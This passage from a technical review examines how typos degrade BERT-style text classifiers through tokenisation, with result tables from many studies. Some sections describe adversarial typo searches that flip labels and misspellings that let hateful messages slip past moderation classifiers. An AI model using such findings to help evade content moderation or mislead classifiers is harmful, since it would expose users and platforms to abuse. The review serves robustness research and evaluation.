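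Kumar and colleagues explain the damage differently. They point out that "nat" is a word for a supporter of national independence, so its vector can't help to approximate "nature". This explanation probably gives too much weight to the dictionary definition. BERT learned its vector for "nat" from every text in which the tokeniser produced that piece, including words that begin with those letters but aren't in its vocabulary. The unfamiliar sequence of pieces is likely to be a bigger problem than the meaning of the first one.

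Next, the model adds a vector for each piece's position. "Beautiful" is spelled correctly in both versions of the review sentence, but it is the tenth piece in the clean version and the twelfth in the misspelled one. This shift probably does little harm, since BERT has seen common words in many positions.

The layers then update every vector with information from the others, which gives the model a chance to repair the damage. BERT was pretrained to fill gaps from context, and the words "about human" narrow down what "natuee" could be. But context often reveals only what kind of word was intended. In "The service was terible", the first three words fit "excellent" just as well as "terrible", so they don't supply the opinion a sentiment classifier needs.

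Matthews, Starr and van Schijndel (2024), in *Semantics or Spelling?*, measured how much one wrong letter changes a word's vector. They replaced one random letter in each of 68,000 words and compared the model's vectors for the original and altered words, averaging the pieces' vectors when a word was split into several. They tested each word alone and with 100 words of surrounding text. The vectors were highly sensitive to spelling, and a single changed letter could reduce the similarity by 60%. The researchers had reasoned that one wrong letter should matter little, given enough context, if the vectors mainly captured meaning. The damage was greatest for words that have few pieces when spelled correctly. Most English words have only one or two, so the common words that BERT represents best are also the most vulnerable.

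These results describe changes in vectors, so they don't show whether a typo changes the label. A classifier may rely on aspects of a vector that the typo doesn't change. Its output layer also normally uses a summary vector that draws on all the words, taken from a marker at the start of the text.

Extra pieces also make the text longer. The review sentence grows from 13 pieces to 17. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) reports similar growth on two standard datasets. At a typo rate of 40%, BERT's input was 29.8% longer for film-review sentences and 29.1% longer for pairs of sentences. BERT accepts at most 512 pieces, and developers often set a lower limit to save computing time. At that growth rate, a 512-piece review would grow to about 665 pieces, and the program would cut off the last 23%, where reviewers often put their verdict. Ordinary typing adds far fewer pieces. If 2% of the words in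 a 400-word review are misspelled and each error adds two pieces, the review gains 16 pieces, which matters only if it was already close to the limit.

A count of extra pieces understates the change because it ignores replacements such as "abd" for "and". *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) instead counts the pieces that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the clean sequence into the noisy one, then divides by the clean length. For the review sentence, that is 8 changes to 13 pieces, or 0.62. At a noise level of 10%, the value for WordPiece was 0.72 with character errors and 0.09 with edits to whole words. About a factor of four in this eightfold gap comes from the choice of unit, since changing 10% of characters affects roughly four times as many words as changing 10% of words. The remaining factor of two arises because a misspelled word usually changes more than one piece.

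### Where the error falls

WordPiece splits a word from left to right, so the pieces before an error usually stay the same. The error changes the piece that contains it, and the pieces after it may or may not match those of the correct spelling. For example, WordPiece splits "effectiveness" into "effect" and "iveness", and "efectiveness" into "efe", "ect" and "iveness", so the ending is unchanged.

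When a word is a single piece in the vocabulary, any change inside it, such as the missing "a" in "beutiful", stops the tokenizer from matching that piece. Dropping the last letter has the same effect. Adding a letter to the end does much less harm, because the tokenizer splits "beautifull" into "beautiful" and "##l", which keeps the original piece.

Li, Liu and Gao (2023) studied how often each outcome occurs, and how much it matters, in *Can Pretrained Language Models Derive Correct Semantics from Corrupt Subwords under Noise?* They took adjectives from a list of positive and negative words and gave each one typo, either a neighbouring-key error or a swap of two letters. They left the first and last letters alone and excluded words of four letters or fewer. A fine-tuned sentiment classifier then labelled each misspelled adjective by itself, and they counted only adjectives that it labelled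 correctly without the typo. The table shows the results for BERT, with examples that illustrate the categories but do not come from the test.

| Effect on the original pieces | Example | Share of typos | Similarity to correct word | Label still right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only piece disappears | tasty → ta, aa, sty | 36% | 0.34 | 59% |
| Several pieces all disappear | s, tun → stu, nn | 14% | 0.41 | 66% |
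| Some pieces survive | effect, iveness → efe, ect, iveness | 49% | 0.58 | 79% |

Half of the typos left none of the word's original pieces intact. When the whole word had been a single piece, the classifier then did little better than the 50% it would get by guessing. Weighted by frequency, the three rows give about 70% correct labels. The loss should be smaller in real text, where the surrounding sentence can help the classifier. However, a list of sentiment adjectives contains many uncommon words that BERT splits even when they are spelled correctly. More words in everyday text are single pieces, so the first row would probably account for a larger share of typos there.

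The size of the surviving piece matters too. Li and colleagues found that a misspelling of "upsetting" that keeps "upset" stays close to the original, while a misspelling of "relish" that keeps only "re" does not. Extra pieces can also do harm, even when every original piece survives. Among words with letters repeated for emphasis, BERT's classifier got 91% right when the extra pieces came at the end, as in "hilariousss", but 74% when they fell between the original pieces, as in "insuubstantial".

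The similarity column shows cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. These scores need a baseline because BERT's vectors tend to point in roughly similar directions whatever the words mean. Li and colleagues compared the correct adjectives with the word "the" and got an average of 0.69. Misspelled adjectives that keep some of their pieces score lower than that against their correct forms, yet the classifier still labels 79% of them correctly. Similarity is therefore a poor guide to how many labels will change, though it may still rank kinds of damage.

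That affects how to read the best-known French results. Benamar, Grouin and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Tokenizers Impact on OOVs Representation with Transformers Models*, drew 100 misspelled words from each of three collections and compared the vector of each with that of its correct form. They used two French BERT-style models:

| Collection | CamemBERT | FlauBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Laws | 0.19 | 0.15 |
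| Customer emails to an electricity company | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Historical medical journal | 0.39 | 0.37 |

These figures are average cosine similarities, not accuracies, since the experiment involved no classifier. Without a baseline for unrelated words, the 0.19 doesn't mean that 19% of the meaning survived. The ranking fits the finding about single pieces. The misspellings from the laws were of ordinary words on the models' lists ("xonditions" for "conditions"), while those from the medical journal were of specialist terms that the models split even when spelled correctly. But scanning software caused the medical errors, and the surrounding texts differed, so Benamar and colleagues advise against comparing the collections directly.

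They also joined CamemBERT's vectors to those of ELMo, an older model that takes letters as input, which raised the similarity to between 0.32 and 0.54. Adding each word's part of speech raised it further, to 0.92 for the emails. This second gain is less impressive than it looks, because adding the part of speech would also move any two adverbs closer together.

Benamar and colleagues found no clear difference in damage between errors at the start, middle and end of a word when they examined customers' own misspellings of "cordialement", "remboursement" and "salutations". They were testing earlier researchers' suggestion that errors at the start do the most damage, because they upset the split from the first piece onwards. This was not a strong test, because at least "cordialement" is a single piece in CamemBERT, so an error anywhere destroys it. Long words with several pieces would be a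 better test, preferably in a model that matches from left to right as BERT does.

The results in that test can be arbitrary, even for nearly identical misspellings. CamemBERT splits "dcordialement" into d, cord, iale, ment and "ccordialement" into c, cord, iale, ment. The two differ only in a stray first letter, but "dcordialement" was closer to the correct word in every model variant. Benamar and colleagues conclude that a misspelling's effect can't be predicted from its type.

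Spacing errors change which pieces WordPiece treats as the start of a word. If someone types "humannature", WordPiece will probably still find "human" at the start, but it can then represent "nature" only as one or more "##" pieces, whose vectors differ from that of the separate word. An extra space inside a word does the reverse, turning the second part into the start of a new word. The typo tests above change only letters, so they cover neither case.

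### Byte-pair encoding and unigram tokenisers

Many BERT-style models use a different tokeniser from BERT's. RoBERTa and FlauBERT use byte-pair encoding (BPE). ALBERT and CamemBERT use SentencePiece, a software package that usually applies the unigram method.

A developer builds a BPE list by starting from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new piece until the list is full. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) explains that the tokeniser splits a new word by breaking it into the smallest units and applying the learned merges in the same order. For example, if the merges are a+t, u+r, n+at, ur+e and nat+ure, in that order, "nature" ends up as one piece. The misspelling "natuee" contains no "ur", so ur+e and nat+ure can't apply either, and the word is split into nat, u, e, e.

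The unigram method starts from a large set of candidate pieces and removes those that help least to describe the training text. Each remaining piece has a probability, and the tokeniser chooses the split whose pieces have the highest product of probabilities. Because it compares whole splits, an error at the end of a word can change the pieces at the beginning, which rarely happens in WordPiece.

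The outcomes are often equally bad. Matthews and colleagues give the example of "contenders" with one wrong letter:

| Model | contenders | contelders |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (WordPiece) | contender, ##s | con, ##tel, ##ders |
| GPT-2 (BPE) | contenders | cont, e, ld, ers |
| XLNet (SentencePiece) | contenders | con, tel, der, s |

No original piece survives in any of them. *LiteToken* (2026) describes an additional weakness of BPE. Its lists contain leftovers from the merging process, such as "sembly", a step on the way to "assembly". In clean text the tokeniser nearly always merges such a piece further, so the model rarely sees it and hardly trains its vector. But the tokeniser splits the typo "asssembly" into "ass" and "sembly". Removing these leftovers had a small benefit for one mid-sized text generator, Qwen-3-8B, reducing the loss on misspelled questions from 1.78% to 0.82%.

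Comparisons of existing models show no consistent winner. In the adjective test, typos removed every original piece in 50% of cases for BERT, 58% for RoBERTa and 51% for ALBERT. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* reports a measure of changed pieces, where lower is better, of 0.72 for WordPiece, between 0.66 and 0.71 for three BPE tokenisers, and 0.86 for one SentencePiece tokeniser. In the French comparison, CamemBERT did slightly better on the laws and FlauBERT on the emails, but Benamar and colleagues considered the gap too small to favour either method.

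All these models differ in their training as well as their tokenisers. To isolate the tokeniser's effect, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, trained 14 text generators of about a billion parameters with the same architecture, text sources and starting values, but each with a different existing tokeniser. They then tested the models on simple multiple-choice questions with and without errors. On English questions with spelling and grammar mistakes, the models lost an average of 11% of their clean accuracy. The model with multilingual BERT's WordPiece tokeniser also lost 11%, the one with GPT-2's BPE tokeniser 7%, and the one with XGLM's unigram tokeniser 10%. On a mixture of typos, scanning errors, spacing errors and look-alike characters, these three models lost 18%, 14% and 12% respectively.

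That makes WordPiece look slightly worse, but the BPE tokenisers alone ranged from 5% to 18% on spelling and grammar. Altıntaş and colleagues caution that they can't attribute a result to any single choice, because existing tokenisers differ in several ways at once, including vocabulary size, the text used to build the vocabulary and the handling of spaces. The method of splitting seems to matter less than these other choices combined.

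### Testing whether the splitting causes the loss

BERT's scores fall when text contains typos, and typos break words into unfamiliar pieces. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the second fact explains the first. As a check, they replaced WordPiece with two other tokenisers, one that kept whole words and one that cut words into runs of up to six characters. The task was to rate how similar two sentences are, and the score is the correlation with human ratings:

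| Tokeniser | Clean text | 5% of characters changed | 10% changed | 15% changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordPiece | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Whole words | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Character runs | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.36 |

Both replacement tokenisers did worse than WordPiece at every error rate, but they also did much worse on clean text. Kumar and colleagues had not retrained BERT, which had vectors only for tokens on the WordPiece list, so even a correct word like "communicates" became an "unknown" symbol. WordPiece had the smallest drop from its own clean score at a 10% error rate (0.24, against 0.28 and 0.27) and the largest at 15% (0.49, against 0.36 and 0.37). The experiment shows that BERT needs the tokeniser it was trained with, but not how much of the loss from typos is due to WordPiece.

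To isolate the cause, a researcher would have to pretrain several models from scratch, identical except for the tokeniser, and test them on the same misspelled text. Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens (2025), in *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation*, did this for encoders. They pretrained a series of BERT models with BPE tokenisers and varied one setting at a time. Then they fine-tuned each model on four standard classification tasks, one on sentiment and three on pairs of sentences. For the misspelled version of the tasks, a program swapped random characters and inserted common spelling errors. Average accuracy depended strongly on the number of pieces on the list:

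| Pieces on the list | Original text | Misspelled text | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78.5% | 71.6% | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 80.1% | 69.8% | 10.3 |
| 32,000 | 81.7% | 68.4% | 13.3 |
| 64,000 | 81.2% | 68.3% | 12.9 |
| 128,000 | 81.4% | 67.4% | 14.0 |

The model with the smallest vocabulary lost about half as much accuracy as the one with 32,000 pieces, a size close to BERT's. It also had the highest accuracy on misspelled text, so it did better whether one compares the drop or the accuracy itself. The difference comes from how the models split words. With 500 pieces, "jumper" becomes j, um, p, er, and a wrong letter typically damages one or two of the four, while with 64,000 the word is a single piece, which a wrong letter removes. When Wegmann and colleagues repeated the experiment with different pretraining text, the drops were almost the same: 6.8 points with 500 pieces, 12.4 with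 32,000 and 13.4 with 128,000.

This is good evidence that splitting causes part of the loss, but it comes from a stress test. In one example, "Where can I find ethical hackers?" became "Wher're cacn I fien ethical hackprs?", with four of six words misspelled. The drops probably describe classifiers that were trained as well as tested on misspelled text, because the estimate of computing time includes three rounds of fine-tuning on these tasks, apparently one for each version of the text. Each setting had only one training run, and the exact figures may not carry over to WordPiece because all the tokenisers used BPE.

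Wegmann and colleagues' results give little support to the idea that a list containing common misspellings helps. Adding a few frequent misspellings does nothing for the many rare ones. The 64,000-piece list has its own piece for "teh" and the 32,000-piece list does not, but the drop is almost the same with both. Lists built from Twitter posts and from Wikipedia each led to a drop of 12.4 points, and a list built from biomedical abstracts did marginally better at 11.9.

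Another way to test whether unfamiliar splits are the cause is to keep the same list of word pieces but vary how words are split during training. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) pretrained a small text generator on randomly varied splits, so the same word appeared sometimes whole and sometimes in pieces. Accuracy on the *TokSuite* questions with neighbouring-key errors rose from 29% to 41%, while accuracy over all the questions fell slightly, from 37.5% to 36.2%. The gain fits the idea that unfamiliar splits are part of the problem, but it is an increase from 12 to 17 correct answers out of 41, which could easily be chance.

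Wrong letters also seem to do damage beyond causing unfamiliar splits. *Broken Tokens?* reports that large text generators cope well with correctly spelled words split in unusual ways. Wegmann and colleagues' encoder with a vocabulary of 500 pieces reads something close to single letters, and misspellings still lower its score by 6.9 points.

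## How much accuracy BERT-style classifiers lose

In 2020 Kumar and colleagues published some of the first measurements of BERT on misspelled text. Besides the sentence-similarity test described above, they fine-tuned the smaller of Google's two original BERT models to label film reviews as positive or negative. One dataset, IMDB, contains 50,000 full-length reviews. The other, SST-2, contains sentences and phrases taken from reviews. A program picked a set share of the characters at random and replaced each with a neighbouring key. The scores are F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

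| Characters changed | Five-letter words misspelled (estimate) | IMDB | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| 2.5% | 12% | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 5% | 23% | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 41% | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 15% | 56% | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 67% | 0.44 | 0.54 |

Random guessing can also produce an F1 below 0.5. If half the reviews are positive and a classifier labels a random share q of all reviews positive, its precision is 0.5 and its recall is q, so its F1 for the positive label is q / (q + 0.5). For q = 0.39, that is 0.44, the same as BERT's IMDB score with errors in 20% of characters. BERT had probably stopped learning anything useful from the full-length reviews by the time 15% of characters had errors.

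The classifier could have learned from misspelled text, because Kumar and colleagues added the errors to the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets. Their figures therefore don't measure how a classifier trained only on clean text performs on misspelled text.

*Beyond Clean Accuracy* provides that measurement for several models of the same generation, though it dates from October 2026. Each model was fine-tuned on 24,000 clean examples and tested on text with simulated typing errors. The two tasks were SST-2 and MNLI. In MNLI, the classifier decides whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

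| Model and task | Clean | 5% typos | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 92.3% | 89.9% | 87.5% | 84.2% | 73.5% |
| Multilingual BERT, SST-2 | 90.2% | 88.9% | 86.7% | 85.1% | 78.4% |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 93.9% | 93.3% | 91.6% | 89.0% | 86.1% |
| BERT, MNLI | 76.2% | 73.7% | 69.0% | 65.5% | 58.1% |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 83.2% | 81.2% | 77.4% | 72.8% | 67.2% |

The typo rates are almost certainly percentages of words rather than characters. If 40% of characters were wrong, nearly every word would contain an error, and BERT's input would have grown by much more than the 30% the study found.

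The two studies agree closely on SST-2 when errors are measured by the share of words misspelled. In the 2020 experiment, BERT lost 9 points of F1 when 5% of characters were changed, which misspells about 23% of words. In the 2026 experiment, it lost 8.1 points of accuracy when 20% of words were misspelled. Changing 10% of characters, which misspells about 41% of words, lowered F1 by 19 points in the 2020 experiment, and misspelling 40% of words lowered accuracy by 18.8 points in the 2026 one. Some of this agreement must be luck, since the experiments differ in their training text, metric and kinds of error. Still, BERT's accuracy in the 2026 experiment fell almost linearly, by a little under half a point for each 1% of words misspelled. If that rate holds when fewer words are misspelled, BERT would lose between half a point and three points on short review sentences with 1% to 6% of their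 words misspelled, as in ordinary writing.

The IMDB scores are harder to explain because BERT lost more on IMDB than on SST-2 at every error rate, even though a full-length review has many more opinion words than a single sentence and should withstand typos better. Misspellings can push the end of a long review past BERT's input limit, but the part that fits is still much longer than an SST-2 sentence. The support vector machine in the Reuters experiment still worked well with an error in every word of its training and test articles, so heavy misspelling doesn't necessarily make a long text unusable. Kumar and colleagues give one score per setting, and an unsuccessful fine-tuning run could produce similar scores.

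### Which word the typo hits

In *Adv-BERT*, Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) tested how much the damage depends on which word is misspelled. They fine-tuned BERT on the two-label version of the same film-review sentences and ranked the words in each test sentence by their gradient. The gradient measures how strongly a small change to a word's vector would affect the classifier's loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. A program then put typos into the words with the largest gradients, those with the smallest, or words picked at random.

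| Maximum typos per sentence | Most influential words | Least influential words | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| 1 | 69.0% | 91.7% | 86.1% |
| 2 | 62.3% | 90.4% | 80.6% |
| 3 | 57.5% | 89.0% | 74.8% |
| 5 | 53.6% | 87.2% | 60.8% |
| 10 | 53.0% | 83.9% | 39.3% |

One typo in the most influential word did more damage than ten in the least influential ones. (Sun and colleagues give 69.0% for that setting in one place and 70.3% in another, but the conclusion holds either way.) In their example, a review complains that a film fails to "inspire reaction in its audience". When "inspire" is misspelled as "inspird", WordPiece splits it into "ins", "pi" and "rd", none of which resembles the original word.

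For the last column, the program chose each word at random, then tried several misspellings of it and stopped as soon as one produced a wrong label. A typo could therefore never correct a mistake, and every additional word gave the program another chance to cause one. This is why the column's final value is well below the 50% that guessing would achieve. Fully random typos could reduce a classifier to guessing but could not make it reliably wrong, so the column should not be read as an estimate of the average case.

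The 6.8-point loss from one typo in a random word is therefore an upper limit on the loss from a truly random typo. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* suggests that the loss from a truly random typo is closer to 2.4 points, which is what BERT lost when 5% of words had typos. That rate is equivalent to one typo in a 20-word sentence.

The first column stops falling at 53.0% because the program kept returning to the words with the largest gradients. After seven typos those words were already misspelled, so it made no further changes. Sun and colleagues point out that an attacker would do better to move on to other words.

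Of the kinds of error they also compared, insertions did the least damage, since a word such as "applee" often keeps most of its original pieces. Hitting the wrong key did the most damage, partly because it can put a digit into a word, as in "9wn" for "own". Substitutions were also the most common uncorrected errors in the phone-typing study by Palin and colleagues.

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, offer a more general explanation of why some changes hurt more than others. They tested BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and an older recurrent network on eight kinds of altered text, and measured how easily each model learned to tell altered text from clean text. The more easily a model learned to detect a kind of change, the more that change hurt its classification. This fits the ranking of typos, because a digit inside a word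 is easier to detect than an extra final letter.

Sun and colleagues tested whether people notice the typos that mislead BERT by showing 100 of the altered sentences to ten volunteers for three seconds each. With one typo per sentence, the volunteers noticed an error in 15.9% of the sentences when it was in the most influential word and in 19.8% when it was in the least influential one. With up to five typos, they noticed errors in 18.8% and 41.3% of the sentences, respectively. Sun and colleagues suggest that errors in very common words stand out, as in "ut's a charming and often affecting journey", which BERT still labelled correctly.

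The result for five typos exaggerates the difference. The program stopped adding typos to a sentence at the first wrong label, and a single typo in the most influential word was often enough to cause one, so many of those sentences probably contained fewer than five errors. The one-typo comparison is fairer, and its gap is only four points. That gap still suggests that a quick proofread won't reliably catch the typos that matter most to a classifier.

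### Short messages with a misspelled key word

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a set of short test messages for hate-speech classifiers. The messages average about nine words, and some contain spelling errors, often in the word that makes them hateful, such as "haet" for "hate" or "cancr" for "cancer". Röttger and colleagues tested two BERT classifiers, one fine-tuned on about 25,000 tweets and one on about 100,000, and Perspective, a commercial moderation service from Google's Jigsaw unit. The table gives the share of hateful messages that each classifier detected. The first row is the average of three tests with correctly spelled, openly hateful messages.

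| Messages | BERT, 25,000 tweets | BERT, 100,000 tweets | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly spelled | 89.5% | 85.2% | 97.6% |
| Adjacent letters swapped | 69.9% | 58.6% | 88.7% |
| Letter missing | 59.3% | 47.9% | 74.3% |
| Space missing ("Deathto all") | 68.1% | 51.1% | 80.1% |

A single misspelling lowered the BERT classifiers' accuracy by 20 to 37 points. These differences are approximate because the correctly spelled messages come from separate tests. They are also much larger than a random typo would cause, because people wrote the test messages by hand and put many of the errors in the decisive word. They are still a realistic enough guide to what happens when an angry user mistypes the key word of a short message.

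The last row covers spacing errors, which most typo generators never make. A missing space did about as much damage as a misspelled word, as one would expect from a tokeniser with separate lists for word beginnings and continuations. HateCheck also includes messages that are deliberately disguised, for example by spaces between all the letters of a word or by digits in place of letters. The BERT classifiers detected fewer than half of these messages.

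### RoBERTa, XLNet and ELMo

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) made the broadest comparison of models from that period. They tested the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, plus the older, letter-based ELMo. They fine-tuned all four on clean text, then added at most one error to each test text. One task was to sort short questions, such as "How many hearts does an octopus have?", into 50 types according to the answer they call for. The score is micro-averaged F1, which equals accuracy when each text has one label.

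| Error | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4 | 93.1 | 92.0 | 84.8 |
| Extra letter | 77.4 | 79.2 | 78.1 | 80.4 |
| Missing letter | 76.2 | 78.9 | 78.3 | 78.5 |
| Neighbouring key | 76.1 | 76.3 | 76.5 | 74.7 |
| Adjacent letters swapped | 76.5 | 76.7 | 75.2 | 75.6 |
| Doubled letter | 78.8 | 80.8 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| Common misspelling | 58.4 | 60.5 | 61.5 | 61.9 |

ELMo lost the fewest points on most errors, but it scored about six points below BERT on clean text, so the four models scored almost the same on misspelled questions. RoBERTa's lead over BERT shrank from 2.7 points on clean text to 0.2 on text with neighbouring-key errors.

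For BERT, misspelling a word was about as harmful as deleting it. When Moradi and Samwald deleted one word from each question, BERT scored 75.1, close to its scores with single-letter errors. The comparison is rough, because they hand-checked the questions with deletions and kept only 200. It does suggest that BERT got little useful information from the pieces of a misspelled word in a short question, though a bag-of-words model would have got none.

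The "33 per cent" loss that Sperduti and Moreo report for RoBERTa comes from the bottom row. RoBERTa fell from 93.1 to 60.5, so the figure is in percentage points. The program took the misspellings in this row from Wikipedia's list of common misspellings. It is unclear why they did more than twice the damage of a random wrong letter. The program may have replaced every listed word it found, since one published example contains both "lenght" and "caostline".

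Other results are also hard to reconcile. Averaged over all the letter-level changes, BERT lost 15.8 points with one error per question but only 18.3 with up to four. If each error had an independent effect, BERT would have lost nearly 50 points with four. In the sentiment task, Moradi and Samwald describe a dataset with five labels but report 92.2% accuracy for BERT, which is about what it scores with two labels. The study is good evidence that RoBERTa and XLNet share BERT's weakness, but the exact losses it reports are less trustworthy than those in *Beyond Clean Accuracy*.

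People could still read the texts despite the errors. Twenty volunteers compared altered texts with the originals and judged that 94% were understandable and had kept their meaning. Each altered text had one to three changes, some of them harmless, such as repeated words. Seeing the originals will have made the task easier.

### Errors that people typed

The errors in *NoiseQA* (Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues, 2021) were slips people made while typing, whereas all the errors so far came from programs or from researchers testing a particular weakness. Three people retyped 1,190 questions. They could see the original question but not their own typing, so they couldn't correct their mistakes. About half of the retyped questions differed from the original.

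The task was question answering, where the model picks out the answer from a given passage, so the scores aren't directly comparable with classification accuracy. F1 here measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

| Questions | Words wrong | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 84.7 | 84.4 |
| Retyped by people | 7.4% | 81.8 | 83.4 |
| Misspelled by a program | 23.9% | 73.6 | 77.0 |

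Human errors seem to be somewhat less harmful than the program's. For each 1% of words misspelled, BERT lost 0.38 points with human errors and 0.46 with the program's, while RoBERTa lost 0.14 and 0.31. BERT's total loss was about four times as large with the program's errors, but most of that gap seems to be due to the program misspelling more than three times as many words. The typists had the correct spelling in front of them, so the test provides little evidence about words that people don't know how to spell.

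Ravichander and colleagues also misspelled 2,716 questions using a filtered version of Wikipedia's list of misspellings, and BERT lost 6.1 points. In Moradi and Samwald's question-answering test, BERT lost 23 points when the text contained common misspellings. The datasets differ, but the smaller loss is another reason to regard the 23-point loss as an outlier.

Results on the same kind of task show how much searching for harmful typos inflates the loss. Sun and colleagues searched for harmful single typos in questions from SQuAD, the dataset Ravichander and colleagues also used. One typo in a randomly chosen word cut BERT's F1 from 88.2 to 60.5, a loss of 27.7 points. BERT lost 11 points when the program in *NoiseQA* misspelled nearly a quarter of the words without looking for harmful typos.

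### A newer encoder

Encoders have improved since BERT, but they are still vulnerable to typos. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) tested Laya, an open classifier that reads a text together with a list of possible labels and gives each label a probability. The version tested uses mmBERT, a multilingual encoder from 2025. For each request to a voice assistant, Laya had to choose from five options what the person wanted, such as a weather forecast or a change to a list.

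After fine-tuning, the model labelled 97.3% of clean English requests correctly, and 94.9% when 10% of the words had typos. This 2.4-point drop nearly doubled the number of mistakes, from 27 to 51 per thousand requests, though it was half of what BERT lost on film reviews at the same typo rate. Without fine-tuning for the task, the model's accuracy fell 6.4 points, from 81.6% to 75.2%.

Brom also searched for the most harmful typos in 200 Portuguese requests. One typo was enough to change the fine-tuned model's answer in 27.5% of them, two in 59% and three in 77.5%. English results were similar. For example, the model classified "open temperature" as a weather query but "open temprature" as a request to play music.

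Even answers the model was very confident in changed. Among the requests whose answers changed, the median probability of the original answer had been 0.9999. This matters in practice because many companies let a classifier act alone when its probability is above some threshold and pass the other texts to a person. Brom chose thresholds that kept the automatic decisions at least 95% accurate on clean English requests, then applied them to requests with typos in 10% of the words, some swapped words and no punctuation. Accuracy fell below 95% for 97% of the thresholds. Typos were probably the main cause, since swapping words and dropping punctuation had almost no effect by themselves.

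### What determines the size of the loss

Dividing each accuracy loss by the share of misspelled words makes the studies roughly comparable. The texts in the last two rows each had one error, so their shares are estimated from text length.

| Test | Words misspelled | Points lost | Points per 1% of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, review sentences (*Beyond Clean Accuracy*) | 10% | 2.3 | 0.2 |
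| mmBERT, assistant requests (Brom) | 10% | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| BERT, retyped questions (Ravichander and colleagues) | 7.4% | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| BERT, review sentences (*Beyond Clean Accuracy*) | 10% | 4.8 | 0.5 |
| BERT, sentence pairs (*Beyond Clean Accuracy*) | 10% | 7.2 | 0.7 |
| BERT, question types, wrong key (Moradi and Samwald) | about 13% | 14.3 | 1.1 |
| BERT, hate speech, swapped letters (Röttger and colleagues) | about 11% | 19.6 | 1.7 |

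Differences in error rate explain most of the gap between the large and small losses. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell to chance with more than half of the words misspelled, a rate that almost no real text approaches. After allowing for the rate, the losses still differ by a factor of about eight, and much of that depends on which words are misspelled. The hate-speech errors cause the largest losses for their rate because they often hit the word that decided the label. In *NoiseQA*, misspelling every noun and adjective in the questions lowered BERT's score by 11.7 points, compared with 6.7 for misspelling every conjunction, pronoun and article.

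How much the task matters depends on the model. With 40% of words misspelled, BERT lost 44% of its above-chance accuracy on film reviews and 42% on sentence pairs, while RoBERTa lost 18% on reviews and 32% on sentence pairs. RoBERTa's gap may be partly because a review often contains several words that point to the same label, whereas the relation between two sentences can depend on a single word. This can't be the full explanation, because BERT lost about the same share on both tasks.

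Text length should matter for encoders as it does for word-count models, but the direct evidence is poor. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, typos did more harm on full-length reviews than on single sentences, for reasons that remain unclear. Brom's results suggest the opposite. With typos in 10% of the words, the fine-tuned model lost 2.9 points on short Portuguese requests but only 0.5 on Portuguese news articles, which it had to label as real or fake. But removing the punctuation from those articles lowered its score by 34 points, because the fake ones contained more exclamation and quotation marks and the model had learned to rely on them. Typos in words left the punctuation intact, so the small loss may have had little to do with length.

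## BERT-style and bag-of-words models compared under the same errors

On short review sentences with ordinary error rates, BERT probably loses between 0.5 and 3 percentage points of accuracy. A bag-of-words model might lose less, but it usually starts from a lower score, so it could still make more mistakes on misspelled text. Developers comparing the two need to know both the drop in accuracy and the accuracy that remains, but few studies report both measures for both kinds of model.

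### What a fair test requires

In a fair test, both classifiers are trained on the same labelled texts and run on the same misspelled test texts. Choosing the errors by watching how one classifier responds would make the test unfair, because the errors would be tailored to that classifier's weaknesses. The results should include each classifier's accuracy on clean and on misspelled text. BERT's pretraining on billions of words gives it an advantage, but a developer who downloads BERT gets that advantage too, so it doesn't make the comparison unfair.

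The accuracy on clean text matters because it determines how much BERT can afford to lose. Suppose BERT leads by g points on clean text, and for each 1% of words misspelled BERT loses b points and the bag-of-words model a points. If both fall in a straight line and b is larger than a, their scores meet when the percentage of misspelled words reaches

g / (b − a)

With a lead of 8 points, b = 0.5 and a = 0.1, typos cancel the lead when 20% of words are misspelled, which is far more than people normally misspell. With the same a and b, a lead of 1 point is canceled at 2.5%, a rate that is common in informal writing. If a is as large as b, typos never cancel the lead.

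### The most harmful single letter

The best-known evidence against BERT comes from Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*. They trained four classifiers to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. One was BERT, and the other three were recurrent neural networks, which process a text in order, one unit at a time. One of these networks took whole words from a list as input, one took letters, and one took both.

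A program then searched each test sentence for a single edit that would produce a wrong label. It could swap two adjacent letters, delete a letter, insert one or replace one with a letter next to it on the keyboard. It never changed a word's first or last letter, and it skipped very common words and those with fewer than four letters. To add a second edit, the program kept the most damaging first edit and searched the remaining words.

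| Classifier | Clean text | One edit | Two edits | Points lost to one edit | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% | 44.5 | 49% |
| Whole words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% | 20.6 | 26% |
| Words and letters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 35.6% | 23.9 | 30% |
| Letters only | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% | 37.7 | 54% |

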